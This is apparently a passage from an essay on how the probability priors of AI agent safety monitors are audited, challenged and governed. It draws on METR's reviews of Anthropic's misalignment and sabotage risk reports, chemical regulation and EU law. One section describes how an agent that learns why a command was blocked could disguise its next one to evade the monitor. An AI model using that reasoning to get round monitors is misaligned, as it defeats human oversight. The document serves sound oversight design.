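Comparing the declared prior with what happened is difficult because when a monitor blocks a deletion, nobody finds out whether it would have done harm. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues named this the selective-labels problem in 2017, in work on judges who decide whether to release defendants before trial. Only released defendants can fail to turn up, so court records don't show what the others would have done.

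The resulting error can be large. If 100 of 100,000 deletions are harmful, a monitor with auto mode's error rates blocks 83 of the harmful ones and about 400 harmless ones.

| How the auditor counts the blocked deletions | Apparent base rate |
|---|---|
| Leaves them out, or counts them all as harmless | About 1 in 5,900 |
| Counts them all as harmful | About 1 in 200 |
| Knows the truth about each one | 1 in 1,000 |

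An auditor who counted only the deletions that ran would wrongly conclude that a prior of 1 in 1,000 was six times too pessimistic. If the developer lowered the prior to match, the monitor would need six times as much evidence to block and would let more harm through. The auditor's error grows as the monitor improves, because fewer harmful deletions run and get counted.

The easiest remedy is to have experts review a random sample of the blocked commands. If they examine 100 of the 483 and judge 17 to be harmful, the base rate is probably between about 1 in 1,400 and 1 in 700, a much narrower range than 1 in 5,900 to 1 in 200. The sample should also include allowed commands, and reviewers should not be told which commands were blocked, because they may otherwise defer to the monitor. They will still have their own priors, and a reviewer who expects deletions to be safe will judge fewer of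 them harmful.

Simulating a blocked command relies less on opinion. The developer copies the project and the folders it links to, runs the command on the copy, and compares the files before and after. This works well for deletions but less well for an email or a payment, whose effects depend on what other people do next. The copy has to include whatever makes the command dangerous. If it leaves out the live files behind a link, the simulation won't show any harm to them.

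Lakkaraju and colleagues used the fact that some judges are more lenient than others. When courts assign cases more or less at random, the defendants a lenient judge releases show what might have happened if a stricter judge had released some of those he detained. A developer can make the same comparison by randomly sending half of its commands to a monitor that blocks at a likelihood ratio of 10 and half to a more lenient one that blocks at 30. Suppose the lenient monitor allows 500 commands with a ratio of about 20. About ten of them should do harm if the prior is 1 in 1,000, but only about one if it is 1 in 10,000. This tests the prior against real outcomes, but it means allowing commands that a stricter monitor would stop, so it is acceptable only where backups make the damage easy to reverse.

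### When a reviewer agrees for different reasons

Anthropic has published assessments of the catastrophic risks from its models and let outsiders review those assessments. The harms involved are much larger than a lost folder, but the reviews show what an outside auditor can learn when the company holds most of the evidence.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* in October 2026. They assessed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment (pursuing goals their developer didn't intend) was low as of July 2026. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report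 "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

Anthropic had relied on a longer chain of claims. Like METR, it argued that its models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. It also considered severe hidden misalignment very unlikely, partly because of its experience with earlier models, and thought safeguards would probably prevent much of the harm. The appeal to earlier models is a prior taken from a reference class, and the usual objection is that the next model may not belong in that class.

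Two sides can each multiply three probabilities, arrive at the same estimate of the risk, and still disagree widely about how that risk would change if the next model turned out to be much more capable.

| | Chance of misalignment | Chance the model is capable enough | Chance safeguards fail | Risk now | Risk if capability rises to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 1% | 10% | 10% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
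| Reviewer | 10% | 0.2% | 50% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 40 |

These figures are invented, but they show why an auditor should report the reasons for a risk estimate as well as the estimate. A regulator who heard only that the reviewer agreed with the developer would not expect their estimates for the next model to differ fiftyfold.

METR's other reviews follow a similar pattern. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) accepted that the risk was low, partly because of the models' limited capabilities, but disputed some of Anthropic's reasoning. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's claim that there was very little risk of catastrophe from a model automating research. METR agreed because of evidence from outside Anthropic's report, including its own tests of the model, and would probably have disagreed based on the report alone. Among other faults, Anthropic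 had counted a missing answer in a small staff survey as a "no".

Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the October review but removed nothing, and Jurkovic and colleagues say they changed none of their conclusions during the company's checks. However, the public version of Anthropic's own report left out examples that the reviewers had read in the internal version. Those examples led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so a member of the public who checked everything Anthropic had published would have been too confident in the monitoring. The reviewers worked only from the internal report and described their review as relatively lightweight, so they couldn't check whether the examples were typical.

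The following month, METR had much more access but could publish less of what it found. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. In the accompanying *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR still published its main conclusions, with a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

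Anthropic's public wording was also firmer than its private wording. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the company publicly said AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. The private version added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private report's leading indicators. A reader of the public version would have had no reason to think the estimate was so close to two.

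A harm monitor's auditor will probably face similar limits, since developers have good reasons to hide examples that would teach attackers to evade the monitor. The auditor can still publish how much the hidden cases changed the estimated prior. If the public cases imply a prior of 1 in 3,000 and the full set implies 1 in 1,000, the auditor can report both figures without revealing any of the hidden commands.

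## Contesting a monitor's prior

An audit tests a monitor's prior over many commands, but someone contesting the prior usually has only one command as evidence, either a deletion that the monitor blocked or one that it allowed. To challenge the prior, they need to know which assumptions led to the decision and what would count as a good argument against those assumptions.

### Who complains

A user has reason to object to a monitor's prior when the monitor blocks a harmless deletion, and so does a colleague who loses files because the monitor allowed a deletion. A developer may object to a prior that a regulator or large customer imposes, because users will blame the developer for the interruptions. A regulator may object to a prior that suits the developer and its customers but leaves other people exposed to harm.

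Most complaints will come from blocked users. In the earlier example of 100,000 deletions, a monitor with auto mode's error rates blocks 83 harmful ones and about 400 harmless ones, and lets 17 harmful ones run. All 400 users whose harmless deletions are blocked see the block. Perhaps 10 of the 17 harmful deletions destroy a colleague's files, and the colleague may not notice for months. If a quarter of those 400 users complain but only one of the ten colleagues traces the loss to the agent, the developer gets 100 complaints about needless blocks and 1 about a harmful deletion. Yet if a harmful deletion is 100 times as bad as a needless block, the 17 deletions do about four times as much damage as the 400 blocks. Some of the 83 users whose deletions were harmful will complain too, because they don't see the damage the block prevented.

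A developer that adjusted its prior to reduce complaints would therefore lower it, whatever the true harm rate. It could correct some of the imbalance by notifying the owner whenever an agent deletes a file that doesn't belong to the user. Notification is harder after a leak of customer records, which may expose thousands of people who have no account with the developer.

### Grounds for a challenge

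Suppose the monitor blocks the usual deletion. Its prior probability of harm is 1 in 1,000, and the links outside the project have a likelihood ratio of 20, which raises that probability to about 2%. This is above the threshold of about 1% set by the cost ratio of 1/100. If nothing else changed, the monitor would allow the deletion only with a prior below about 1 in 2,000, so a user who disputes only the prior has to argue that it should be below that figure.

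The user might argue that the developer chose the wrong reference class. The figure of 1 in 1,000 comes from all deletions, but this deletion was in a disposable test environment, where 4 of 40,000 logged deletions did harm. That is 1 in 10,000, with a plausible range from about 1 in 37,000 to 1 in 3,900, all of it below the tipping point. This challenge is strong, but it would be much weaker if the user had searched through twenty groupings for the one with the best record, so a reviewer should ask why the user chose to group deletions by test environment.

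A prior can also be out of date, and then the colleague may be the one with grounds to contest it. The monitor may have allowed the deletion that destroyed the colleague's files because its prior was 1 in 5,000, which the developer had measured on the previous version of the agent. The new version has done harm in 5 of 5,000 deletions. A prior of 1 in 1,000 would have led to a block, but the plausible range for the new rate, from about 1 in 3,100 to 1 in 430, includes the tipping point between allowing and blocking. Whether the colleague's challenge succeeds therefore depends on how much proof the reviewer demands.

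Double counting is easier to show. A monitor with a prior of 1 in 10,000 might detect the links and also read a warning from the operating system that the folder contains links. If it gives each a likelihood ratio of 20, it multiplies the odds by 400, reaches a posterior of about 4% and blocks. But the warning appears whenever there are links, so it adds no further evidence, and the correct posterior is about 0.2%. The user can make this argument without data on how often deletions do harm.

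A user can accept all of the developer's counts and still dispute what it counted as harm. Of the 100 harmful deletions behind the prior of 1 in 1,000, perhaps 70 destroyed files that someone restored from a backup within minutes. The user could reasonably say that such a loss is only 5 times as bad as a needless block, not 100 times. The expected loss from allowing the deletion then falls from about 2 units to 0.66. Blocking it has an expected loss of 0.98, so the monitor should let it run. The developer's counts are accurate, but it made a value judgment that is hard to see when it put both sorts of loss under one label.

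A developer who counts only the user's losses leaves out the colleague's, and a whole group's losses can be left out in the same way. An average rate of needless blocks of 0.4% could mean 0.1% for most commands and 10% for the 3% that come from one team, whose build tool puts outside links in every folder. For that team, the links aren't evidence of harm. Lowering the prior for everyone would be the wrong remedy, because the mistake is in the likelihood ratio the monitor assigns to the links.

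### What a statement of reasons should contain

Nobody can make these arguments if the monitor reports only that it blocked the command. A useful statement about the blocked deletion might look like this.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Prior | 1 in 1,000 |
| Source of the prior | 100 harmful deletions in a log of 100,000, all by the previous version of the agent |
| What counted as harm | The loss of any file, including files with a backup |
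| Evidence and its strength | Links that lead outside the project; likelihood ratio 20 |
| Posterior | About 2% |
| Blocking threshold | About 1%, from a cost ratio of 1/100 |
| Prior at which the decision would flip | About 1 in 2,000 |

A user who reads this can see at once that the log covers an older agent and that it counts files with backups.

The last row resembles the counterfactual explanations that Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed in 2017. They wanted people to learn what would have changed the decision, without having to understand how the system works inside. Clément Henin and Daniel Le Métayer distinguish explanations, which describe how a system reached its output, from justifications, which show that the output meets some outside standard. "The folder contains links" explains the block, but to justify the block the developer also has to defend the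 prior and the cost ratio.

A language-model monitor can't reliably fill in this table, because the prior it outputs may not be the one it uses. The developer can instead enter the range an audit found, such as 1 in 3,000 to 1 in 1,000, and label it as an estimate of how the monitor behaves.

Someone also has to be able to act on the challenge. Research on contestable AI covers how to build systems that people can dispute and correct. Kars Alfrink and colleagues reviewed this work in 2022 and listed four features such a system needs besides explanations: built-in safeguards, controls for users, a way to request human review, and tools that let outsiders scrutinise the system.

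An appeal form may not satisfy the people who use it. In 2020, Kristen Vaccaro and colleagues tested ways to appeal social media moderation decisions in an online experiment. None of the designs made people see the process as fairer, more accountable or more trustworthy than having no appeal. In their written appeals, people criticized the decision, the goals of moderation and the system's inconsistency. The experiment measured perceptions, so it doesn't show that appeals fail to correct mistakes. But someone who objects to a monitor's prior is similarly objecting to the whole system, and reversing one block doesn't change the prior the monitor applies to the next command.

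### Default assumptions in chemical regulation

Chemical regulators have decades of experience with published starting assumptions that outsiders can challenge. The best known applies to substances that cause cancer. Toxicologists test high doses on rats, but people usually meet the substance at doses thousands of times lower. The linear no-threshold default bridges the gap by assuming that the extra risk shrinks in proportion to the dose and disappears only at a dose of zero. In a typical assessment by the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), analysts estimate the dose at which an extra 10% of animals would get tumours, then draw a straight line down to zero:

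**extra risk at a low dose = 10% × low dose ÷ dose that causes 10% extra tumours**

At one ten-thousandth of that dose, the extra risk is 1 in 100,000. If the substance has a safe threshold instead, the extra risk may be zero. As with dioxin, no practical animal test could distinguish these cases, so the assumption determines the risk estimate, as a prior does after a long record without harm.

In 1983, a committee of the US National Research Council recommended that federal agencies write such assumptions down in advance and apply them to every chemical. The linear default is deliberately protective, and in practice anyone who wants a looser limit has to supply the evidence. Under the EPA's 2005 guidelines, that evidence must establish how the substance causes tumours and that the process isn't linear at low doses. The same guidelines tell assessors to start from the data and use a default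 only where the data run out, but the linear default still applies if the mechanism remains unclear.

In 2009, a second committee proposed a more explicit test, under which the EPA would depart from a default only for a "clearly superior" alternative. It also warned about unwritten defaults, such as agencies' tendency to treat untested chemicals as if they posed no risk. A monitor does much the same with kinds of harm that its instructions don't mention.

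Challengers won in the case of chloroform, which forms when water companies disinfect drinking water with chlorine. At high doses, it causes liver and kidney tumours in rodents. By the late 1990s, the evidence suggested that it does this by killing cells, which the body then replaces, so doses too low to kill cells should be safe. In March 1998, the EPA announced that it was therefore considering a health goal of 300 parts per billion. In December, it set the goal at zero, in line with the linear default, which assumes that any dose carries some risk, and said it wanted to consult further. The Chlorine Chemistry Council, an industry group, sued. In 2000, a federal appeals court struck down the zero goal, because the law required the EPA to use the best available science and the agency's own reading of that science supported a threshold.

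The victory did not change the enforceable limit, which stayed at 80 parts per billion for chloroform and three related chemicals combined. The goal was never binding on water companies. When the EPA set a new goal in 2006, it chose 70 parts per billion, not 300. By the agency's figures, an adult could safely drink water with 350 parts per billion if they had no other exposure to chloroform. In 1998, the EPA had assumed that drinking water supplied 80% of a person's exposure, which gives roughly 300. In 2006, after the industry had defeated one default, the EPA applied another. It assumed that drinking water supplied 20%, which gives 70. Similarly, a developer could tighten a monitor's threshold after a user gets its prior lowered.

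A monitor's developer could publish a default prior of, say, 1 in 1,000 for environments with no record, and ask for evidence from anyone who wants a different figure. This is fair to a customer who wants a lower prior, because the customer usually holds the logs. But a colleague who wants a higher prior has no logs, so requiring evidence would defeat most of these challenges, even correct ones.

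The outcome also depends on the reviewer's standard of proof. Starting from a uniform prior, the probability that the new agent's true harm rate was above the tipping point was about 96% after it did harm in 5 of 5,000 deletions. The colleague wins if the reviewer requires a probability above 50%, but narrowly loses if the reviewer requires 97.5%. A lower standard for people who ask for caution would match the protective aim of the linear default, though users would face more needless blocks.

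One documented loss can be strong evidence when the record is otherwise clean. After 10,000 harmless deletions, one harmful deletion doubles the estimated probability of harm if the monitor started with a Beta(1, 999) prior, and raises it about elevenfold if the monitor started with a Beta(0.1, 99.9) prior. A report from the colleague with one ruined folder may therefore be more informative to the developer than complaints from the hundred users who were interrupted.

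### What European law gives a challenger

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, and the EU's AI Act each contain a right that looks relevant.

| | Article 22 of the GDPR | Article 86 of the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Which decisions | Solely automated ones about a person, with legal or similarly significant effects | Those an organisation bases on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, with similar effects |
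| What the person gets | Human intervention, a chance to give their view, and a way to contest the decision | An explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision |
| Applies from | 25 May 2018 | 2 August 2026, though the rules on which systems are high-risk start later |

A blocked deletion will rarely qualify under either, because wasting a few minutes of someone's time is hardly a legal effect. The colleague has a weaker case, because nobody made a decision about the colleague.

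The text of *Article 86*, as reproduced by the AI Act Service Desk, narrows the right further. The person must believe that the decision harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights, and must ask the organisation that used the system, not its developer. The system must also be on the Act's list of high-risk uses, which includes employment, education and law enforcement. If a monitor overruled an employer's hiring agent, a rejected job applicant might be able to ask what part the monitor played. It is unclear whether the monitor's prior would count as one of the "main elements".

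Article 86 also excludes one item on the list, the safety components of critical infrastructure such as water and electricity supply. The preamble to European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, describes a safety function as preventing or reducing risks to people or property. A monitor that checks an agent's commands to a water company's pumps could easily fit that description. If it does, people would have no right under Article 86 to an explanation of its decisions, even though the stakes are among the highest for any monitor.

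The right in Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026, the general starting date set by the Act's *Article 113*. But the July amendments delayed the classification of listed systems as high-risk until 2 December 2027, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* explains. It isn't clear what effect the right will have between those dates. Even after that, AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, expects it to have limited practical effect, because it covers only high-risk systems and is overshadowed by the equivalent right in the GDPR.

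An explanation is still useful because, as Austria's social ministry, the Sozialministerium (2025), points out, people often need one before they can claim compensation or go to court. The Act also lets people complain to a market surveillance authority, a remedy that *Section 4* lists alongside the right to explanation. The colleague could complain without being the subject of a decision, but would have to allege a breach of the Act, and a badly chosen prior isn't necessarily a breach.

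Article 22 is stronger where it applies, because it lets people contest the decision, although Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban noted in 2021 that the GDPR leaves the procedure largely undefined. Two rulings by the EU's Court of Justice have made Article 22 more relevant to systems that produce probabilities. In 2023, the court held that a credit agency's score, a probability that someone will repay, can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. A monitor's estimate of how likely a payment is to be fraudulent might qualify by the same reasoning.

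The other ruling, in February 2025, concerned a customer in Austria who could not get a €10-a-month phone contract after an automated credit check. The court held that such a person has a right to learn the procedure and principles actually used on their data. It suggested that showing how far different personal data would have changed the result might be an adequate explanation. This resembles a tipping point, but the court had in mind changes to the person's data, not to the base rate behind the score.

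Article 22 may change, because the European Commission proposed amending it in November 2025. The campaign group EDRi (2026) objected that the amendment would move away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), EDRi then welcomed an early compromise text from the Council, which represents national governments, because the text appeared to drop the change. The Council agreed its negotiating position in October 2026. According to White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, talks can begin once the European Parliament agrees its own position, so the existing Article 22 still applies.

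### Disclosure and evasion

Developers have a serious objection to publishing a monitor's reasons for blocking commands. Someone who knows what the monitor looks for can disguise a harmful command, and an agent that reads why its last request was blocked can adjust the next one. Even if one explanation reveals little, thousands would let an attacker work out which commands the monitor allows and which it blocks, much as an auditor does with test cases.

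The objection applies mainly to the details of the evidence. Someone who knew exactly which features the monitor checks, and how heavily it weighs each one, could find it much easier to disguise a command, but it wouldn't help them to know that the prior is 1 in 1,000 and comes from last year's log. The developer can therefore publish the prior, its source, the definition of harm and the cost ratio with little risk, and describe the evidence only in general terms. That gives users what they need for most challenges, though they can't spot double counting without seeing the separate pieces of evidence.

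A confidential reviewer can examine the disputed information on the challenger's behalf. In the Austrian case, the Court of Justice held that a company claiming trade secrets must give the information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the challenger may see. The AI Act provides some similar powers. Under the July amendments, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces some of the Act's rules, can order companies to give it access to their AI systems and explain them, and can appoint outside experts and auditors. Its authority covers systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, which seems to include a monitor like Anthropic's.

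However, those powers are for the AI Office's own investigations into breaches of the Act. The company under investigation can see the file, on terms that protect other parties' business secrets. The amendments don't give a similar right to the person who complained, who may see only the AI Office's published decision.

In a confidential review, any reviewer may also lack facts that a colleague knows, such as that a folder of old logs holds the only copy of a year's work, and the colleague can't correct a mistake in evidence they have never seen. British courts have faced a harsher version of this problem. Since 1997, in some immigration and security cases, a security-cleared lawyer called a special advocate has been able to see the secret evidence and argue for the person affected, but generally can't discuss it with them afterwards. In 2009, the House of Lords ruled that people under control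 orders, which restricted the movements of terrorism suspects, must learn enough about the allegations to give their special advocate effective instructions. The equivalent for a monitor would be to tell the colleague the prior, its source and the general type of evidence. The colleague could then tell the reviewer that the log predates the current agent, without learning how to get a harmful command past the monitor.

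## Who should set the prior, and how it may be changed

Even when someone shows that a monitor's prior is wrong, a person or body with the authority to change it has to do so. Today that is usually the developer, but an auditor, a regulator, an expert panel or a body representing the affected public could hold that authority instead. Choosing among them is difficult because the people who know most about how often agents do harm tend to have a stake in the answer, and the people with the most to lose know least about the rate.

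### Five candidates

The developer has the best information for setting the prior because it holds the logs and knows when the model behind an agent changes. It can also correct a prior within hours of an incident. But its interests differ from those of other people the agent can harm. Suppose a harmful deletion is 100 times as bad as a needless block, but the developer bears only a tenth of the damage because the rest falls on other people. For the developer, the deletion is only 10 times as bad, so it would want the monitor to block when the odds of harm exceed 1/10 instead of 1/100. If it has publicly promised to use the 1/100 threshold, it can get the same blocking decisions by dividing the prior odds by ten.

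Making developers pay for all the damage would remove this incentive for ordinary losses, but no company can pay for a catastrophe that costs more than the company's assets. Competition adds to the pressure. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed the published safety policies of twelve AI companies and found that several measure risk relative to their competitors, which could weaken standards across the industry. If every developer set its prior a fifth below the industry average at each annual revision, the average would fall to about a ninth of its starting level in ten years.

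An independent auditor has no agent to sell and can pool evidence from several developers. If the agents are similar enough to count as one group, pooling five logs of 10,000 harmless deletions each lowers the upper 95% limit on the harm rate from about 1 in 3,300 to about 1 in 17,000.

But the developer usually chooses and pays the auditor. In a two-year experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo and colleagues studied pollution audits at 473 factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Under the usual system, in which factories chose and paid their auditors, auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report a factory as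 compliant, and the factories polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from changing the payment alone.

An auditor who sets a prior also can't credibly audit it afterwards. Desai (2026) makes a similar point in *Schellman CEO* about firms that help design the safety controls they later assess. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI audits and would benefit from strict rules about who may do them, but the argument is sound. In a related dispute in banking, Xiao (2026) reports in *Rising reliance on internal auditors spooks regulators and industry* that risk managers warn the United States is replacing government supervisors with auditors, which could compromise independence.

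A regulator can set a default prior before anyone knows whose product it will help, and apply it to every developer. That would stop developers from competing by lowering their priors. But a single default can't fit every setting. Suppose the regulator sets a prior of 1 in 1,000 for all deletions, when the true rate is 1 in 10,000 in test environments and 1 in 200 on hospital servers. With a cost ratio of 1/100, every monitor would block at a likelihood ratio of 10, when the threshold should be 100 in test environments and 2 on hospital servers. Separate defaults would help, but they would still be slow to change. The EPA took eight years to settle its health goal for chloroform, while developers replace the models behind their agents several times a year.

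An expert panel is most useful where there is no record of harm, because it can break an unprecedented accident into steps and give a whole distribution for its probability. Independent experts are hard to find, since many of the people who understand how agents fail work for the developers or rely on them for access to data. Including these people brings in the developers' interests, but the panel would lose much of the available knowledge without them.

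The affected public has the best claim to decide which losses count and how bad they are, and LawZero also leaves it to people to define harm. A representative body could speak for the colleague whose files are behind a link, who has no contract with the developer and no seat on a technical panel. But it would have no special knowledge of how often deletions destroy such files, and would have to rely on someone else's account of the logs.

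### What happens when organisers ask the public

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 American adults what rules a chatbot should follow. Participants used an online tool called Polis to propose 1,127 rules and cast 38,252 votes on one another's proposals. The organisers combined the popular proposals into a list, which shared about half its content with Anthropic's own, and trained one model on each list. The model trained on the public's list showed less bias on a test covering nine social categories, and did about as well as the other in language and mathematics.

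This shows that members of the public can write usable rules for an AI system, but the organisers didn't ask them how likely any harm was or how much risk they would accept. The organisers also influenced the final list by deciding which statements to merge.

Meta and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab used a slower method the same year. They surveyed 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States about chatbots, before and after the participants discussed the subject in small groups and questioned experts. This method would suit a question about the cost ratio better, because few people have an opinion on how many needless blocks are as bad as one lost folder until they have thought about both.

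A 1979 study by Paul Slovic and colleagues shows why organisers should not ask the public for a single judgment of "risk". Several groups rated 30 activities and technologies, including 40 members of the League of Women Voters (a US civic group) and 15 professional risk assessors. The League members ranked nuclear power as the riskiest, while the professionals ranked it twentieth. Yet the League members estimated that nuclear power killed fewer people in an average year than anything else on the list. They were worried about an exceptionally bad year. Their worry partly reflected a belief about how likely a disaster was, which belongs in a prior, and probably also a judgment that killing many people at once is especially bad, which belongs in the cost ratio.

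The public inquiry into Britain's Sizewell B nuclear power station, which reported in 1987, recommended that the safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, publish the level of risk it considered tolerable. It did so in 1988, setting upper limits on the annual chance of death at about 1 in 1,000 for workers and 1 in 10,000 for members of the public. The public didn't choose these limits, but people could now dispute them without also disputing the engineers' estimates of how often reactors fail.

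AI companies have done very little to seek outside guidance or public input on how much risk to accept. Stelling and colleagues gave nearly all of them 0% on this measure.

### One body for the prior and another for the threshold

If experts are better at estimating frequencies and the public has the better claim to judge losses, an expert panel could set the prior and a public body could set the cost ratio, which determines the blocking threshold. Jeffrey's separation of probabilities from decisions supports this arrangement. But what the monitor blocks depends on the cost ratio divided by the prior odds, so either body can cancel the other's choice by adjusting its own.

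| Step | Prior | Cost ratio | Likelihood ratio needed to block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each body gives its honest figure | 1 in 1,000 | 1/100 | 10 |
| The panel thinks the monitor interrupts too much and lowers the prior | 1 in 5,000 | 1/100 | 50 |
| The public body sees more lost files and lowers the cost ratio | 1 in 5,000 | 1/500 | 10 |

The monitor blocks at the same threshold as before, but the published prior and cost ratio are now both wrong, and other people may use them. An insurer who relied on the panel's prior would expect 20 harmful deletions in every 100,000 instead of 100. A developer who applied the new cost ratio to network requests, with an honest prior of 1 in 1,000, would build a monitor that blocks at a likelihood ratio of 2 instead of 10.

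The two bodies can also conflict by accident if they define harm differently. In the earlier log of 100,000 deletions, 30 destroyed files for good and 70 destroyed files that had a backup. If a permanent loss is as bad as 100 needless blocks and a loss with a backup is as bad as 5, the average loss is as bad as 33.5 needless blocks. This example assumes that the evidence is equally strong for both kinds of loss.

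| What the panel counts | What the public body values | Prior | Cost ratio | Likelihood ratio needed to block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All losses | The average loss | 1 in 1,000 | 1/33.5 | 30 |
| Unrecoverable losses | An unrecoverable loss | 1 in 3,333 | 1/100 | 33 |
| Unrecoverable losses | The average loss | 1 in 3,333 | 1/33.5 | 100 |
| All losses | An unrecoverable loss | 1 in 1,000 | 1/100 | 10 |

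The first two rows give nearly the same result because recoverable losses add little to the total. In the last two, the monitor is about three times too lenient or too strict, even though both bodies are honest and careful. Someone therefore has to set the definition of harm before either body starts work. The public body is the natural choice, since the definition determines whose losses count.

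Even then, the developer can override both bodies by changing the likelihood ratio assigned to the evidence. If the bodies' prior and cost ratio mean that a block requires a likelihood ratio of 10, the monitor will block the deletion of a folder whose outside links are assigned a ratio of 20. If the developer assigns those links a ratio of 4 instead, the deletion runs, even though the prior and cost ratio haven't changed. Having separate bodies set the prior and the cost ratio makes it more important for an auditor to check the likelihood ratios.

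Publishing the prior and the cost ratio can prevent most of these problems if people can check each figure separately. The panel should publish its prior as a forecast, such as "about 100 of the next 100,000 proposed deletions will destroy files", which reviewers can later compare with a sample of real cases. The public body should publish its cost ratio as a comparison of losses, such as "one destroyed folder is as bad as 100 needless blocks", and use the same comparison for the same loss in other monitors. Each should commit to its figure before seeing the other's, and the panel should set its prior without knowing the number of interruptions, as in the NRC's seismic studies.

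After that, each body should have to give the right kind of reason for a change. New evidence about how often harm happens can justify a new prior, and new evidence about how badly harm or interruption affects people can justify a new cost ratio. In the first example, the panel would have had to explain why it expected fewer harmful deletions, and "users are annoyed" would not have justified the change. A panel could still invent a reason, but if harm is common enough to measure, comparing the forecast with what happened would eventually expose it.

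### Rules for changing the prior

A prior that never changed would be useless, so the rules have to distinguish updating from revision. Updating lowers the estimate as harmless deletions accumulate, and it needs no approval. Revision replaces the starting point, and it needs control because it can change the estimate without any new data. For example, switching from a Beta(1, 999) prior to Beta(0.1, 99.9) after 10,000 harmless deletions cuts the estimate about ninefold.

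Pre-registration means recording the prior, the reference class, the definition of harm and the conditions for revision before anyone sees the results, as the FDA asks drug companies to do. Without it, a developer can search for a record that makes the risk look low. Suppose the true harm rate is 1 in 1,000 and twenty customers each have a log of 1,000 deletions. About seven of those logs will show no harm. A developer who reads all twenty and then picks one of the seven as the reference class will get a misleadingly low prior, even though the data are real.

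Version records let outsiders see what changed and why. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies' safety commitments had weakened over time. They argue that without a change log and reasons, observers can't easily tell a sensible adjustment from a retreat. Such records matter more under California law, which requires large developers to publish their safety policies and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of those policies. This gives a company a reason to loosen its policy before breaking it.

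METR's (2025) example safety framework, drawn mainly from the EU's code of practice, is a good template that any developer can copy. A later version includes a change log and sections on what triggers a reassessment and what the reassessment should contain. For a monitor, the record should also list the assumptions behind the prior, such as "the agent can't reach shared folders". Wisakanto and colleagues point out that developers often don't write such assumptions down, and that when one fails, the whole safety assessment may fail too.

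The record has to cover the monitor itself as well as the document that describes it. Replacing the language model behind a monitor can change its implicit prior even if its instructions stay the same. If the monitor used to start blocking at likelihood ratios between 10 and 30 and now starts between 30 and 100, the developer should treat that as a revision.

An expiry date prevents an old prior from staying in use just because nobody has reviewed it. But if the old figure remains in force after that date, nobody has a reason to renew it. If a more cautious default replaces it, such as 1 in 500 instead of 1 in 1,000, a monitor with a cost ratio of 1/100 starts blocking at a likelihood ratio of about 5, and the developer has a reason to bring its evidence on time. However, users get extra interruptions if the reviewer is late.

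Some events should force a review before the expiry date. These include a new model behind the agent, because the old log may no longer apply, and a new permission, such as access to payments. Reviewers should also revisit the prior if they find many more harmful actions than it predicts. If the prior is 1 in 10,000, they should expect about one harmful action among 10,000, including any they find among the blocked commands. If that rate were right, they would find four or more only about 2% of the time, so four is a reasonable trigger. If the true rate were five times as high, they would find four or more about 73% of the time.

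A prior that is too high is harder to detect in this way. At a true rate of 1 in 10,000, a run of 10,000 actions includes no harm about 37% of the time, so a run without harm is weak evidence for a lower rate. This supports a rule that lets the developer tighten a monitor at once but requires notice and more data before loosening it. Emergency tightening should have an expiry date, because otherwise the monitor could become stricter after every incident until users turn it off.

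A developer also needs a rule for when its largest customer threatens to leave over blocked commands. Suppose the customer's agents ran 10,000 harmless commands last month and the monitor blocked 40. That is the number expected from auto mode's published error rate of 0.4%, so the complaint is not evidence that the prior is wrong. It is evidence of how much interruptions hurt this customer, which might justify a different cost ratio on machines where only the customer's own files are at risk. If the developer banned changing the prior in response to a single commercial complaint, the argument would have to be about the cost ratio, where people can see it.

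The ban shouldn't stop a customer from proving a mistake. If the complaint shows that the monitor counts the same evidence twice, the developer should correct the likelihood ratios for everybody. The ban also shouldn't apply equally to reports of harm, because one confirmed loss can greatly change an estimate based on a clean record. A developer could still evade the ban by waiting for a second complaint, so the ban is useful mainly when someone outside the company can read the reasons recorded for each revision.

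### One shared prior or several monitors

If every developer used the same published prior, they could pool their data, a successful challenge would correct every monitor at once, and no developer could choose a more lenient prior. But a mistake in the shared prior would also affect every monitor. Using several monitors with different priors seems like a safeguard against this.

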